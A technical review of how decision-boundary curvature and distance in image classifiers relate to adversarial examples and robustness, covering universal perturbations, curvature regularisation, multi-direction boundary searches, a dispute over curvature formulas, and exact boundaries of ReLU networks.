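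Suppose that the boundary near every image is flat and at distance 1, and that the normals for different images all lie in the same m-dimensional subspace. Adding a fixed vector v to an image moves it across the boundary if the component of v along the normal is at least 1. A random vector of length ρ in the subspace typically has a component of about ρ/√m along each normal, so a length of the order of √m is enough for either v or −v to change the label of most images. In a linear classifier with ten labels, the normals span nine dimensions, so √m is 3, whereas random noise on CIFAR-10 has to be about 55 times as long as the distance to the nearest boundary. But the normals of deep networks spread over many more dimensions than there are labels, so the flat model predicts much larger universal perturbations than the ones that work.

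Now let the boundary wrap around the image like a circle of radius R, with its nearest point at distance r. A step sideways, parallel to the tangent plane, leaves the circle after a distance of

√(2Rr − r²).

A sideways step, perpendicular to the shortest path from an image to the boundary, never crosses a flat boundary. If the boundary is at distance r and curves around the image with radius R, a sideways step of about 4.4r reaches it when R is 10r, and a step of about 14r reaches it when R is 100r. The step reaches the curved boundary in either direction, whereas a straight line through the image crosses a flat boundary in at most one direction. If the boundary curves around most images along the same direction, the same sideways step changes most of their labels.

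This depends on the neighbouring region wrapping around the image, because where it bulges towards the image instead, the boundary curves away from the sideways path. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call the wrapping curvature positive, because in their equations F increases away from the image. If the neighbouring region does bulge towards images on average, the directions of universal perturbations are exceptions.

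Their theorem concerns a subspace of m dimensions. Write k for how tightly the boundary wraps, and measure lengths in units of the nearest distance. If the boundary wraps at least this tightly around nearly all images, in most directions of the subspace, then some vector with a length of roughly

1/√k + C/(k√m)

changes nearly all of their labels, where C depends on the share of images allowed to keep theirs. The first term is the sideways step. The second allows for vectors that happen to lean away from the nearest boundary point, an effect that shrinks as the subspace grows. The wrapping has to hold throughout a neighbourhood as large as the perturbation, so the curvature at one point isn't enough.

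To test the theorem, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues averaged the second-derivative matrices at boundary points near 100 CIFAR-10 images and kept the subspace of directions in which the boundary curved most tightly around the image on average. LeNet's boundary also curved around validation images on average in these directions, as long as the subspace was small. They then drew random vectors from the subspace and scaled them to a fifth of the length that random noise needs to change most labels. These vectors changed the labels of nearly 85% of validation images. An earlier algorithm changed about as many, but it needs at least 2,000 training images. Random vectors from the subspace spanned by the boundary's normals, which would be the one to use under the flat model, changed fewer labels.

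This is good evidence that the subspace is useful for finding universal perturbations. Training a network on a few of these perturbations offers little protection because the subspace contains many others that look quite different. The subspaces for LeNet and NiN partly overlapped, which helps explain why a universal perturbation made for one network often works on another.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues infer that a robust classifier has to suppress these shared directions. Jetley and colleagues reply that this would also remove much of what the network uses to classify. They illustrate the problem with AlexNet, an ImageNet network whose inputs are 227 pixels wide. They shrank 2,000 test images to 100 pixels and enlarged them again, which removes fine detail. DeepFool perturbations made for the original network changed every label without this processing and only 41.65% with it. But accuracy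 on unperturbed images also fell, from 57.75% to 48.10%. When the perturbations were made ten times larger, which is still only about 1.5% of the length of the images, they changed 88.30% of the labels, so the processing gave less protection than the first test suggested.

### Does curvature make a classifier fragile?

The experiments so far show that classifiers are sensitive along curved directions, but they don't establish that the curvature causes the sensitivity. Jetley and colleagues got much the same results when they replaced the curved directions with the leading singular vectors of a collection of DeepFool perturbations, which depend only on first derivatives. The logits change quickly along these directions as well as curving, so an attack may succeed because of the slope, and the curvature may only indicate where the slope is steep.

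One way to separate the two is to train a network to be less curved and see whether it becomes more robust. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues tried this in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (2018), after seeing that adversarial training flattened the boundary and moved it further from the images, in slices through those images. They saw this in ResNet-18 networks that had been trained on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and then trained on adversarial examples for 10 or 20 more passes through the data.

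However, they measured the curvature of the loss. They computed the eigenvalues of its matrix of second derivatives with respect to the input at 100 test images, and these fell sharply after the extra training. As a result, a one-step attack became almost as effective as a 20-step one. If the loss is nearly linear around an image, the first gradient already points in about the right direction. On CIFAR-10, one gradient step reduced the original network's accuracy to 38.0%, and 20 steps reduced it to 0.2%. After the extra training, the figures were 61.0% and 56.9%.

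They also derived a link between the curvature of the loss and the distance to the boundary for two labels. Let c be the amount by which the loss has to rise before the label changes, g the gradient of the loss at the image, and ν the largest eigenvalue of its second-derivative matrix. If the loss is quadratic near the image, the distance to the boundary is at least

(|g|/ν)(√(1 + 2νc/|g|²) − 1).

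With |g| = 1 and c = 1, the lower bound is close to 1 for very small ν, 0.5 for ν = 4 and 0.25 for ν = 24. An upper bound of the same form, with |g| replaced by the component of g along the most curved direction, also falls as ν rises. So more curvature brings the boundary closer if c and g stay the same. Training changes all three, so the formula alone can't settle the question.

For the experiment itself, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues added a penalty to the ordinary loss:

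|∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)|².

Here ℓ is the loss, h is a small step size and z is a unit vector made from the signs of the gradient's entries. The penalty is large if the gradient changes over a short step. They trained two networks with it for 20 passes and attacked them with 20 gradient steps that could change each pixel value by up to 8 out of 255. These are the results on CIFAR-10, with "clean" meaning accuracy on unaltered images:

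| Network and images | Ordinary training | Curvature penalty | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, clean | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| ResNet-18, attacked | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| WideResNet, clean | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |
| WideResNet, attacked | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |

On SVHN, the penalty raised accuracy under attack from 0.9% to 28.4%, compared with 33% for adversarial training. The gains don't seem to come merely from making gradients less useful for attacks. A 100-step attack still left the WideResNet with 41.1% accuracy, and a gradient-free attack left it with 44.5%.

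Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues conclude that lower curvature is a driving cause of the robustness that adversarial training produces. Their experiment does show that a network can become much more robust without training on adversarial examples. It is weaker evidence about the decision boundary, because the loss and the boundary can differ in curvature. With two labels and a linear F, for example, the usual loss, log(1 + e^(−F)), is curved along the normal to the boundary even though the boundary is flat. Multiplying both logits by ten changes the curvature of the loss without moving the boundary.

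The penalty also applies along a direction close to the gradient, which is roughly normal to the boundary nearby, whereas boundary curvature depends on the tangent directions. So the penalty mainly controls how the loss changes on the way to the boundary, and it may keep the boundary at a distance without changing its shape much. However, the loss also became less curved in random directions, and its surface came to resemble that of the adversarially trained network.

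Curvature can also fall when training does not target it directly. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024), a penalty on the size of the gradient reduced a normalised measure of curvature by more than three orders of magnitude, and adversarial training reduced it by nearly as much. These results are equally consistent with low curvature causing robustness and with low curvature being a side effect of keeping the network insensitive to small changes.

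Robustness can also fall when the activation function is too flat. Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, varied how sharply the activation function bends and trained networks adversarially. Robustness was highest when the function's largest second derivative was between 4 and 10, and it fell on both sides of that range. They attribute the fall below 4 to networks that can't represent complex enough functions. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) had earlier found that gently curved activation functions largely prevent robust overfitting, in which a network keeps getting more robust on its training images but not on new ones. Both results concern the activation function, and neither measures the curvature of the decision boundary.

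A limit on curvature helps prove robustness even if curvature doesn't cause fragility. The lower bound above on distance assumed a quadratic loss, but it holds for any smooth loss if no second derivative near the image exceeds ν. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) shows how to compute such a limit from limits for the individual layers, and proposes adding it to the training loss as a penalty.

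Sun (2025), in *Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack*, estimated the curvature of the boundary itself in ordinary and robust networks. Each estimate comes from a plane through an image. Sun fits a circle to a stretch of the boundary in that plane and takes one over its radius, using only the labels that the network returns. He did this for 100 pairs of images per network and averaged the logarithms of the estimates, grouped by how far the boundary point was from the image. The table shows the groups nearest to the image, at distances of 1 to 2 for CIFAR-10 and 30 to 40 for ImageNet:

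| Network | Accuracy under attack | Average log of estimated curvature |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 0% | −0.63 |
| CIFAR-10, robust to Euclidean changes | 66.44% | −1.75 |
| CIFAR-10, robust to Euclidean changes | 78.80% | −3.32 |
| CIFAR-10, robust to Euclidean changes | 83.68% | −3.12 |
| CIFAR-10, robust to per-pixel changes | 54.92% | −1.90 |
| CIFAR-10, robust to per-pixel changes | 57.14% | −1.64 |
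| CIFAR-10, robust to per-pixel changes | 59.64% | −1.70 |
| CIFAR-10, robust to per-pixel changes | 67.73% | −3.03 |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 0% | 3.24 |
| ImageNet, robust to per-pixel changes | 26.24% | 0.59 |
| ImageNet, robust to per-pixel changes | 29.22% | 0.80 |
| ImageNet, robust to per-pixel changes | 34.96% | 0.17 |

Every robust network has a flatter boundary than the ordinary network of the same design. If the logarithms are natural, it is flatter by a factor of about 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10 and about 11 to 22 on ImageNet. Sun also writes that curvature tracks the exact degree of robustness, but the numbers support this only loosely. The most robust CIFAR-10 network doesn't have the flattest boundary, and the least robust of the four trained against per-pixel changes has a flatter boundary than the next two in order of robustness.

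A small adversarial change would also cross different stretches of boundary from those in the table. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network that Paiton and colleagues attacked had lost all its accuracy by a distance of 0.5. The estimates depend on the settings, too. In a separate check on the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, at the same distances, the average logarithm was between 1.49 and 1.79, compared with −0.63 in the main comparison. That gap is about as large as many of the gaps between ordinary and robust networks. Because one over a radius has no sign, the estimates can't distinguish a boundary that wraps around the image from one that bulges towards it, although the two have opposite effects on a sideways step.

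Flatness doesn't accompany every kind of robustness. Sun also measured three ImageNet networks built to withstand common image damage such as blur. Their averages were between 2.71 and 2.87, only a little below the ordinary network's 3.24, and weren't clearly related to how robust each network was.

Another of Sun's comparisons is evidence against a simple causal link between curvature and how easily an attack succeeds. In the ordinary ImageNet network, at distances of 30 to 40, the average logarithm of the estimated curvature was 3.24 for the border with one particular label and −0.89 for the border with any other label. The second border is much flatter, yet attacks generally get close to the image faster when any wrong label will do. Sun concludes that estimated curvature can't simply be read as a measure of an attack's ease.

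## How near the boundary lies in fifty directions at once

The distance from an image to its nearest boundary point describes only one direction. To find how many separate directions lead to a nearby boundary, Paiton and colleagues searched for the smallest change that alters an image's label, then for the smallest such change perpendicular to the first, and so on until they had fifty, each perpendicular to all the earlier ones. They did this for 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten per label, on ResNet-50 and the larger WideResNet-70-16, using one ordinarily trained and one adversarially trained copy of each network.

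### The search

Each step looks for a change δ to the image x that minimises

1/L(x + δ) + c|δ|.

L is the network's loss for the correct label, so the first term shrinks as the network becomes more wrong, and the second term favours short changes. A binary search sets the weight c. The network must give x + δ a wrong label, every pixel value must stay between 0 and 1, and δ must be perpendicular to all the changes found so far.

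Earlier methods instead chose perpendicular directions first and then clipped any pixel value outside the allowed range, which changes the direction. When Paiton and colleagues repeated two of these methods on 100 MNIST images, no pair of directions was still exactly perpendicular after clipping.

A perfect search would never find a shorter change at a later step, because each step has fewer changes to choose from. A real search gives only an upper bound on the shortest distance at each step, and a poor choice early on affects every later step. The later distances can also overstate the distance to the boundary. Suppose two flat stretches of boundary both lie at distance 1 from the image, and their normals are 60° apart. The first change runs along one normal and has length 1. The second has to be perpendicular to the first, so it meets the other stretch at a slant, at a distance of 1/sin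 60°, or about 1.15.

If the boundary were one flat sheet, the search would stop after one direction, because no step perpendicular to that direction would meet the sheet. For a linear classifier with ten labels, the search would stop after at most nine directions, because the normals to the boundary span nine dimensions. On the trained networks, the search found fifty directions for each of the 100 images. The boundary must therefore bend around the images or come near them again in other places.

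### Distances in the first ten directions

At a length of 0.25, the ordinary ResNet-50 had an accuracy of 1.91% in the first direction and 10.48% in the tenth. For the adversarially trained one, the figures were 79.93% and 90.83%. Paiton and colleagues got these numbers by multiplying the share of the 100 images that kept their label by the network's accuracy on unaltered images, so 1.91% means that two images kept their label. Converted back to counts, their results show how many of the 100 images had a label change within a given length:

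| Network and length | 1st direction | 2nd | 5th | 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 0.1 | 46 | 34 | 17 | 12 |
| Ordinary, 0.25 | 98 | 95 | 92 | 89 |
| Ordinary, 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Adversarially trained, 0.1 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Adversarially trained, 0.25 | 12 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Adversarially trained, 0.5 | 28 | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| Adversarially trained, 1 | 60 | 40 | 28 | 19 |
| Adversarially trained, 2 | 97 | 94 | 85 | 81 |

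In the ordinary network, the median distance to the boundary is above 0.1 in the first direction and below 0.25 in the tenth. The tenth is therefore less than 2.5 times the first, and interpolating between the rows suggests about 1.6 times. This is very close, since a flat boundary would never appear in the tenth direction. If one evenly curved sheet were responsible, the sideways-step formula would put it at a distance of √(2Rr − r²), where r is the nearest distance and R is the sheet's radius. For that distance to be 2.5r, R has to be about 3.6r, so the sheet would have to curve quite tightly around the image.

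Adversarial training moves the boundary farther away in all ten directions. By the same interpolation, the median nearest distance is about 0.11 for the ordinary network and 0.85 for the adversarially trained one, seven or eight times as far. The two ordinary networks had similar distances despite their different designs. Among the adversarially trained networks, WideResNet-70-16 had a more distant boundary than ResNet-50, consistent with its higher accuracy under attack. Paiton and colleagues conclude that the training method matters much more than the architecture. That holds for these four networks, but both designs are residual networks (networks with connections that skip some layers), so the comparison covers a narrow range of architectures.

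Perturbations for the adversarially trained ResNet-50 became visible at around the twentieth direction, while those for the ordinary ResNet-50 became visible only beyond the fiftieth. A perturbation's length only partly predicts how visible it is. For the adversarially trained network, a perturbation of length 1.12 made a ship look like a car at first glance, but a slightly longer one, of length 1.2, left a horse clearly recognisable.

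All the CIFAR-10 results come from one training run per network. Paiton and colleagues justify this with MNIST, where they trained networks from five random starting points and found that distances varied less between runs than between images. The tables show a large difference between the MNIST and CIFAR-10 results, although Paiton and colleagues describe them as largely consistent. For the ordinary MNIST network, at a length of 2, the label changed for about 98% of the digits in the first direction but only about 5% in the tenth. For more than 95% of the 500 digits, the search found fewer than 30 directions.

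The limits on pixel values probably explain much of this. A digit consists mostly of black background at 0 and white strokes near 1, so the background can only get lighter and the strokes can do little but darken. If two changes both lighten the background and darken the strokes, every pixel they share adds a positive amount to their inner product, so they can be perpendicular only if they alter entirely different pixels. Each new direction on MNIST must therefore avoid most of the pixels used by earlier ones, whereas a photograph has many pixels with intermediate values that can move either way. The number of nearby directions the search finds depends on the images as well as the boundary.

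The fifty directions also show which labels lie near an image. Paiton and colleagues measured the variety of these labels by their entropy, which is zero if all fifty directions lead to the same wrong label and highest (about 2.20, using natural logarithms) if they are spread evenly over all nine wrong labels. For ResNet-50, the average entropy rose from 1.52 with ordinary training to 1.70 with adversarial training, and it rose for every label except bird and ship. Paiton and colleagues take this as a sign that, after adversarial training, the labels near an image are less related to what the image resembles.

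For WideResNet-70-16, average entropy rose only from 1.59 to 1.66, and it fell for four of the ten labels. For cat images, it rose from 1.56 to 1.97 in ResNet-50 but fell from 1.53 to 1.41 in WideResNet-70-16. Each of these figures is based on ten images, so such reversals aren't surprising. The search along fifty directions also reaches much farther from the image in an adversarially trained network, so it could find more labels even if the arrangement of the regions hadn't changed.

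### Between the fifty directions

The boundary can be close to an image along fifty directions and still be far away in the directions between them. To test for this, Paiton and colleagues took the subspace spanned by an image's first m directions, for each m up to 50. They drew 100 random directions in each subspace and used bisection to find the distance to the boundary along each one. They then divided the longest of these distances by the longest distance along any of those m directions.

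If the boundary were a sphere centered on the image, every distance would be the same and this ratio would be 1. If it were a cube centered on the image, with a face at each end of every axis, the corners would be √m times as far away as the faces, or about 7.1 times in 50 dimensions.

But 100 random directions would almost never come close to a corner of a 50-dimensional cube. This table gives the distances for the simple shapes, as multiples of the distance along the axes:

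| Shape in 50 dimensions | Median random direction | Farthest of 100 random directions | Farthest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sphere | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cube, with faces at both ends of each axis | 2.9 | about 3.7 | 7.1 |
| Faces at only one end of each axis | 3.2 | about 5 | unlimited |

The last row may be the fairest comparison, since the search finds a boundary at only one end of each axis. Flat faces would produce a measured ratio of about 4, although comparing that with 7.1 would suggest a shape much rounder than a cube. Differences in length between real axes lower the ratio further, because random directions tend to hit the nearer faces first while the ratio divides by the longest axis.

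Paiton and colleagues plot the ratios but don't give their values. They describe the variation between the axes as minimal, but say the boundary is less often much farther away. They also report that distances grow smoothly and ever more slowly as dimensions are added. This is good evidence that the boundary stays fairly close across much of the subspace, but a modest ratio isn't enough to show that it curves smoothly from one axis to the next.

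The distances also leave out random directions along which the boundary lay outside the range of allowed pixel values. Paiton and colleagues dropped up to 60% of directions for the ordinary network and up to 40% for the adversarially trained one. A direction can fail because the boundary is far away, or because the image has pixels that are already at 0 or 1. Dropping directions for the first reason removes long distances and makes the boundary look closer than it is. On MNIST, 90% of directions failed in the ordinary network's six-dimensional subspaces.

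The adversarially trained network had smaller ratios. Enlarging a shape doesn't change its ratio, so this network's region seems to be rounder within the subspace as well as bigger. However, the two networks lost different shares of their directions, which could account for some of the difference in ratios.

Random sampling was precise enough to estimate the average distances. For one image in 50 dimensions, ten repeats with new random directions gave an average distance of 0.0933 with a standard deviation of 0.0007. The longest of 100 distances varies much more from one sample to the next.

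### Pockets and protrusions

Paiton and colleagues present their results as evidence that adversarial examples are neither isolated nor caused by sharp protrusions of the boundary. The results count against simple versions of both ideas, but neither of the papers that Paiton and colleagues cite for these ideas proposes quite what they reject.

They attribute the idea of isolation to Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, the paper that introduced the term "adversarial examples". It describes these examples as low-probability "pockets" that are hard to find by random sampling around an image, and suggests that the pockets may be like the rational numbers, which make up a vanishing share of the number line but lie arbitrarily close to every point on it. Such pockets would be rare but not isolated. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon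 of Adversarial Examples* (2016) objects that the analogy doesn't explain why a network would learn such a strange rule.

If the pockets were small separate bubbles, most lines between the fifty axes would miss them and continue for a long way. The smooth growth in distance is evidence against this, at least for the directions that stayed within the pixel range. The pockets could still be rare, because a 50-dimensional subspace has zero volume in a 3,072-dimensional space, and random noise has on average only 1.6% of its squared length in it. An attack confined to 50 random directions would also do badly. If the boundary is flat, it lies √(3072/50), or about 7.8, times as far away in a random 50-dimensional subspace as in the full space. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) tested attacks in random subspaces of different sizes and found that their success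 follows the pattern of a linear model.

The results cited as evidence for pockets could also occur without them. Szegedy and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST and made it misclassify every training image with changes averaging 0.058 per pixel. Random noise of 0.1 per pixel, almost twice as large, caused no errors, and noise of 0.3 per pixel caused errors on only 5% of the images. If the boundary were a single flat sheet, it would be about 1.6 away, which is the length of a change of 0.058 on each of 784 pixels. Noise of 0.1 per pixel moves the image along the sheet's normal by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1, so crossing the sheet would take a movement of 16 standard deviations. With noise of 0.3 per pixel, crossing would take more than five standard deviations, which almost never happens, so a flat sheet would lead to even fewer errors than the 5% observed.

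*A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* (Yu, Hu and colleagues, 2019), the source cited for protrusions, proposes that a natural image lies close to the border with every other label, but that very few directions lead to a border within a short distance. The paper includes a sketch of such a boundary but does not measure its shape. It tests a detector that adds noise to an image and counts how many gradient steps it takes to change the label. An unaltered image should withstand the noise but change its label after a few steps. Against attackers who knew about the detector, it caught at least 49% of altered ImageNet pictures while wrongly flagging 20% of unaltered ones.

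Few directions lead to a nearby boundary even if the boundary is flat. In 3,072 dimensions, fewer than one direction in 10¹⁹⁰ meets a flat sheet within twice the distance to its nearest point. Fifty such sheets would raise that share at most fiftyfold, which is still practically zero. Paiton and colleagues' results are therefore compatible with Yu and colleagues' proposal. CIFAR-10 is also a poor test of the proposal, because Yu and colleagues report that it violates both of their assumptions. Their CIFAR-10 network could withstand only a tenth as much noise per pixel as their ImageNet network, and they expect images with fewer pixels to lie farther from the boundary.

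The curvature measurements are better evidence against literal spikes. At the tip of a needle pointing towards the image, the boundary bends away from the image in every tangent direction, so all the principal curvatures have the same sign. Paiton and colleagues found both signs at every boundary point they examined.

### Curvature near the images

For these measurements, they trained versions of the networks with ELU, an activation function that equals x for positive inputs and eˣ − 1 for negative ones. Unlike ReLU, which has a sharp corner at zero, ELU has a continuous slope, and its second derivative exists everywhere except at zero. The change had little effect on accuracy, with or without attacks. But the measurements describe the ELU networks, whereas a ReLU network with similar accuracy has a boundary made of flat pieces and creases.

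Computing every principal curvature takes a lot of computation, so they used fewer images. For ResNet-50 they used 50 images and the first ten directions from each, and for WideResNet-70-16 they used ten images and eight directions from each. They compared boundary points near the images with points on the boundary between two test images with different labels. They also computed curvature within subspaces by restricting the curvature matrix to either the directions the search found or random directions.

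The boundary was more curved near the images than between test images, and more curved within the searched subspaces than within random ones. The second result is partly an artifact of the method, since a search for short perpendicular changes tends to find directions in which the boundary bends. Still, it agrees with Fawzi and colleagues' finding that adversarial perturbations concentrate in the most curved directions.

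Adversarial training reduced curvature at both kinds of boundary point, especially near the images. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had seen the same flattening in their work on curvature regularisation. The two networks differed less within random subspaces, where the boundary has little curvature to reduce.

A boundary's curvature depends on its size as well as its shape. If a boundary were enlarged sevenfold around the image, all its curvatures would fall to a seventh, just as a larger ball has a flatter surface. Adversarial training increased the distance to the nearest boundary point by about that factor. Comparing the products of curvature and distance to the boundary would separate a change of shape from a change of size, but Paiton and colleagues compare the curvatures themselves. Their results show that the boundary became flatter over a step of fixed length, which is what matters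 for an attack of fixed size, but not how much of the flattening is due to the greater distance.

### The dispute over curvature formulas

Paiton and colleagues argue that earlier formulas for boundary curvature are wrong and that only theirs is correct. The earlier formulas use the matrix PHP/|∇F| but differ in whether they scale the gradient to length one when building the projection P. This scaling matters for the disc of radius 2, with F = 4 − x² − y². At (2, 0), where the gradient has length 4 and H is −2I, the scaled version gives the true curvature, −0.5, and a zero for the normal direction.

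If P is built from the unscaled gradient, it multiplies the normal direction by 1 − 4² = −15. The normal direction then has the eigenvalue −2 × 15² / 4 = −112.5, which is a large false curvature alongside the true one. On a network's boundary, where H usually mixes normal and tangent directions, the error can also affect the other eigenvalues.

The criticism of the unscaled formula is therefore justified, but it is less clear whether anyone computed curvatures with it. Fawzi and colleagues print it, but they describe P as the projection onto the tangent space and keep only the nonzero eigenvalues. That fits the scaled version, so the mistake may well be only in the printed formula. The errors that Paiton and colleagues report for the unscaled formula don't match the printed version either. For a circle of radius 1 with F = x² + y², the false eigenvalue is 9 and the true curvature is 1, so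 the average error over the two eigenvalues is 4, but their table lists 24.

Their own method treats the boundary as the graph of a function. Near a boundary point, it solves F = 0 for the last coordinate, n, as a function g of all the others, and computes the curvature from the second derivatives of g. Let subscripts denote derivatives, so that F_ab is the second derivative of F with respect to coordinates a and b. Differentiating F = 0 twice gives

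g_ab = −(F_ab + F_an g_b + F_bn g_a + F_nn g_a g_b) / F_n.

The order of differentiation can't matter, so swapping a and b must leave the result unchanged, as it does here. Paiton and colleagues print the second term as F_bn g_b instead of F_an g_b. Their version changes when a and b are swapped, so it can't be right in general. It gives the correct values when a and b are the same coordinate but can be wrong for any other pair.

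Their test on spheres couldn't have revealed this error. A sphere's matrix of second derivatives is a multiple of the identity, so F_an and F_bn are zero in any set of perpendicular coordinates, and the wrong term disappears. Their other published test, on a hyperboloid, starts from a surface already given as a graph and doesn't use this formula.

Rotating the coordinates first so that the last axis lies along the gradient also makes the slip harmless. The boundary is then tangent to the other axes at the point, so g_a and g_b are zero there and only −F_ab/F_n remains. Paiton and colleagues recommend a rotation for numerical stability but don't specify which one. Their code may use the correct formula anyway. If it uses the printed formula with some other rotation, their curvatures are wrong by an unknown amount.

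When the last axis points along the gradient, their method gives exactly the same curvatures as the earlier formula with the scaled gradient, except for the zero in the normal direction. Including that zero in the average for a CIFAR-10 boundary would change the mean curvature by only about 0.03%, so earlier measurements made with the scaled gradient are still valid.

The sign of the curvature is a bigger problem. The main text of Paiton and colleagues defines it by the convention used here, but the limit they state for curvature at the nearest boundary point fits only the opposite one. They put the image's own label first in F = f_i − f_j and state that this order fixes the sign. But the order has no effect, because reversing it changes the sign of every derivative of F and these changes cancel in the formula for g. The sign depends instead on the direction of the last axis, which the paper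 doesn't give. If the axis points along the gradient, into the image's own region, the signs agree with the convention used here. If it points the other way, they are reversed. So the negative mean curvature that they report near images in ordinarily trained networks could belong to a boundary that wraps around the image or to one that bulges towards it.

Within the searched subspaces, the slow growth in distance hints that the boundary wraps around the image rather than bulging towards it at each axis. If it wraps around, a single sheet can cross several perpendicular axes at short distances. If it bulges at each axis, it has to fall back between them, and should lie farther away along the random directions than a set of flat faces would. But fifty directions are a small part of the 3,071 along which a CIFAR-10 boundary can bend, and the average curvature over all of them could still have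 the opposite sign.

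## Exact boundaries of networks built from linear pieces

A ReLU neuron is active when its input is positive and outputs zero otherwise. For a fixed set of active neurons, the network only multiplies by constants and adds, so every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. All inputs with the same set of active neurons form a linear piece. Its sides are flat, because each one lies where some neuron's input is zero. On one piece, the difference between two logits is

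F(x) = a·x + b,

and the slope a and the offset b change from piece to piece.

Inside a piece, the boundary is the set where a·x + b = 0, a flat facet that ends at the sides of the piece, where it meets the facets of neighbouring pieces at folds. The curvature κ is zero on every facet and has no finite value at a fold, so a ReLU network's boundary bends only at the folds. With three or more labels, facets also meet where three labels tie, which can happen in the middle of a piece. As *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks* (2026) points out, finding the nearest point on one flat sheet is trivial. The difficulty of finding it on the whole boundary comes from the number of pieces and how their facets join.

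With two inputs, one ReLU neuron and any number of linear neurons, very little can happen. *DeepShare* (2025) proves that such a network has either no boundary, one straight line, two parallel lines, or two straight parts that meet where the ReLU neuron switches. Two ReLU neurons are enough for a more interesting boundary:

F(x, y) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(y) − 1.

The lines x = 0 and y = 0 divide the plane into four pieces. Where both coordinates are positive, F = x + y − 1, and the boundary is the diagonal from (1, 0) to (0, 1). Where only x is positive, the boundary is the part of the line x = 1 below (1, 0). Where only y is positive, it is the part of the line y = 1 to the left of (0, 1). Where neither is positive, F is −1, so there is no boundary. The full boundary runs up the line x = 1, turns left by 45° at (1, 0), and turns left by another 45° at (0, 1).

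In higher dimensions, a fold bends the boundary in only one direction. F is continuous, so where a single neuron switches, the slope can change only perpendicular to the side that the two pieces share. On a CIFAR-10 boundary, one fold therefore leaves 3,070 of the 3,071 tangent directions flat. A measurement with a step short enough to cross only a few folds will detect only a few curved directions, whatever the network has learned. This may explain some of the flatness that Fawzi and colleagues found; how much depends on how many neurons switched within their step.

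### What smoothing does to a corner

To get a finite curvature at a corner, one can replace ReLU with a smooth approximation such as softplus:

s(x) = log(1 + e^(βx)) / β.

The larger β is, the more closely softplus follows ReLU. Near (1, 0), the curvature of the smoothed boundary is very nearly

κ = β p(1 − p) / (1 + p²)^(3/2),

where p is the slope of softplus at y, which rises from 0 to 1 as the boundary passes the corner. The curvature peaks at p ≈ 0.38, where it is about 0.19β.

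| β | Peak curvature | Length of boundary containing the middle 90% of the turn | Total turn at the corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.9 | 0.64 | 45° |
| 100 | 19 | 0.064 | 45° |
| 1,000 | 192 | 0.0064 | 45° |

The total turn is the curvature integrated along the boundary, and it equals the angle between the normals at the two ends. The normal points along the x-axis far below the corner and, by symmetry, along (1, 1) halfway up the diagonal, so the total turn is 45° for every β.

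A peak curvature from a smoothed ReLU network therefore mostly reflects the choice of β. Using the same β for every network doesn't solve the problem. If we multiply the weights into both neurons by ten and divide the weights out of them by ten, the ReLU network still computes the same function, but the peak curvature of its smoothed version rises tenfold. The ELU networks of Paiton and colleagues avoid this problem because they were trained with a smooth activation.

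Finite differences have a similar problem. Comparing the gradient just below (1, 0) with the gradient a distance h further up gives an estimated curvature of 1/h if the corner lies between the two points, and zero if it doesn't. When the step crosses the corner, the estimate is 10 for a step of 0.1 and 1,000 for a step of 0.001. A shorter step gives larger values at fewer points. These two effects cancel in a plain average over the whole boundary, as long as the folds are further apart than the step, but not in a median, a maximum or an average of logarithms. Sun averaged logarithms, which may be one reason his estimates for the same network changed so much with the settings. Comparisons between networks are still meaningful if the step in input space is the same.

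Folds also bias measurements taken at the boundary point nearest to an image. In the example, the region where F is negative is convex. The corner (1, 0) is the nearest boundary point to (2, 0.5), which lies outside this region, and to every other input in a 45° wedge. A corner is never the nearest point to an input inside the region, because some facet is always closer. A fold of angle θ that wraps around an image is at least r tan(θ/2) away from the nearest boundary point, where r is the distance from the image to that point. Nearest points therefore often lie on folds that point at the image, but never on folds that wrap around it. This alone would produce an average in which the neighbouring region bulges towards the image, which is the most likely reading of the imbalance that Fawzi and colleagues reported.

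### Cutting a plane along the neurons' zero lines

Because the facets are flat, a computer can find them exactly instead of searching for boundary points. *SplineCam* (Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues, 2023) does this on a two-dimensional slice of input space, often the plane through three images.

The method starts with a polygon in the slice. Each first-layer neuron is zero along a straight line in that plane, and the program computes where these lines cross each other and the polygon's edges. The crossings and the segments between them form a graph. To find the cells, the program takes an edge, searches for the shortest other route through the graph between its ends, and records the resulting loop as a cell. It then repeats the search from the loop's other edges.

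Within each cell, the first layer is linear, so the second layer's neurons are also zero along straight lines there. The program cuts each cell along these lines, then does the same for each later layer. Finally, it draws the segment where F = 0 in each cell that contains one, and these segments together form the boundary. In the example above, the first layer cuts a square around the origin into four cells, and the last step draws the three segments.

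The computing time depends mainly on the number of cells. A thousand lines can divide a plane into at most 500,501 cells. For a random one-layer network with 1,000 neurons and 8,002 inputs, Humayun and colleagues found 132,569 cells in 134 seconds. Deeper networks take longer. VGG-16, an image network with 138 million parameters, took about seven minutes for roughly 1,000 cells. These times are for a machine with eight graphics processors. Humayun and colleagues had also replaced the standard max-pooling layers in the VGG networks, which keep the largest value in each small patch. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) notes that the software can't handle max-pooling, although the theory covers it.

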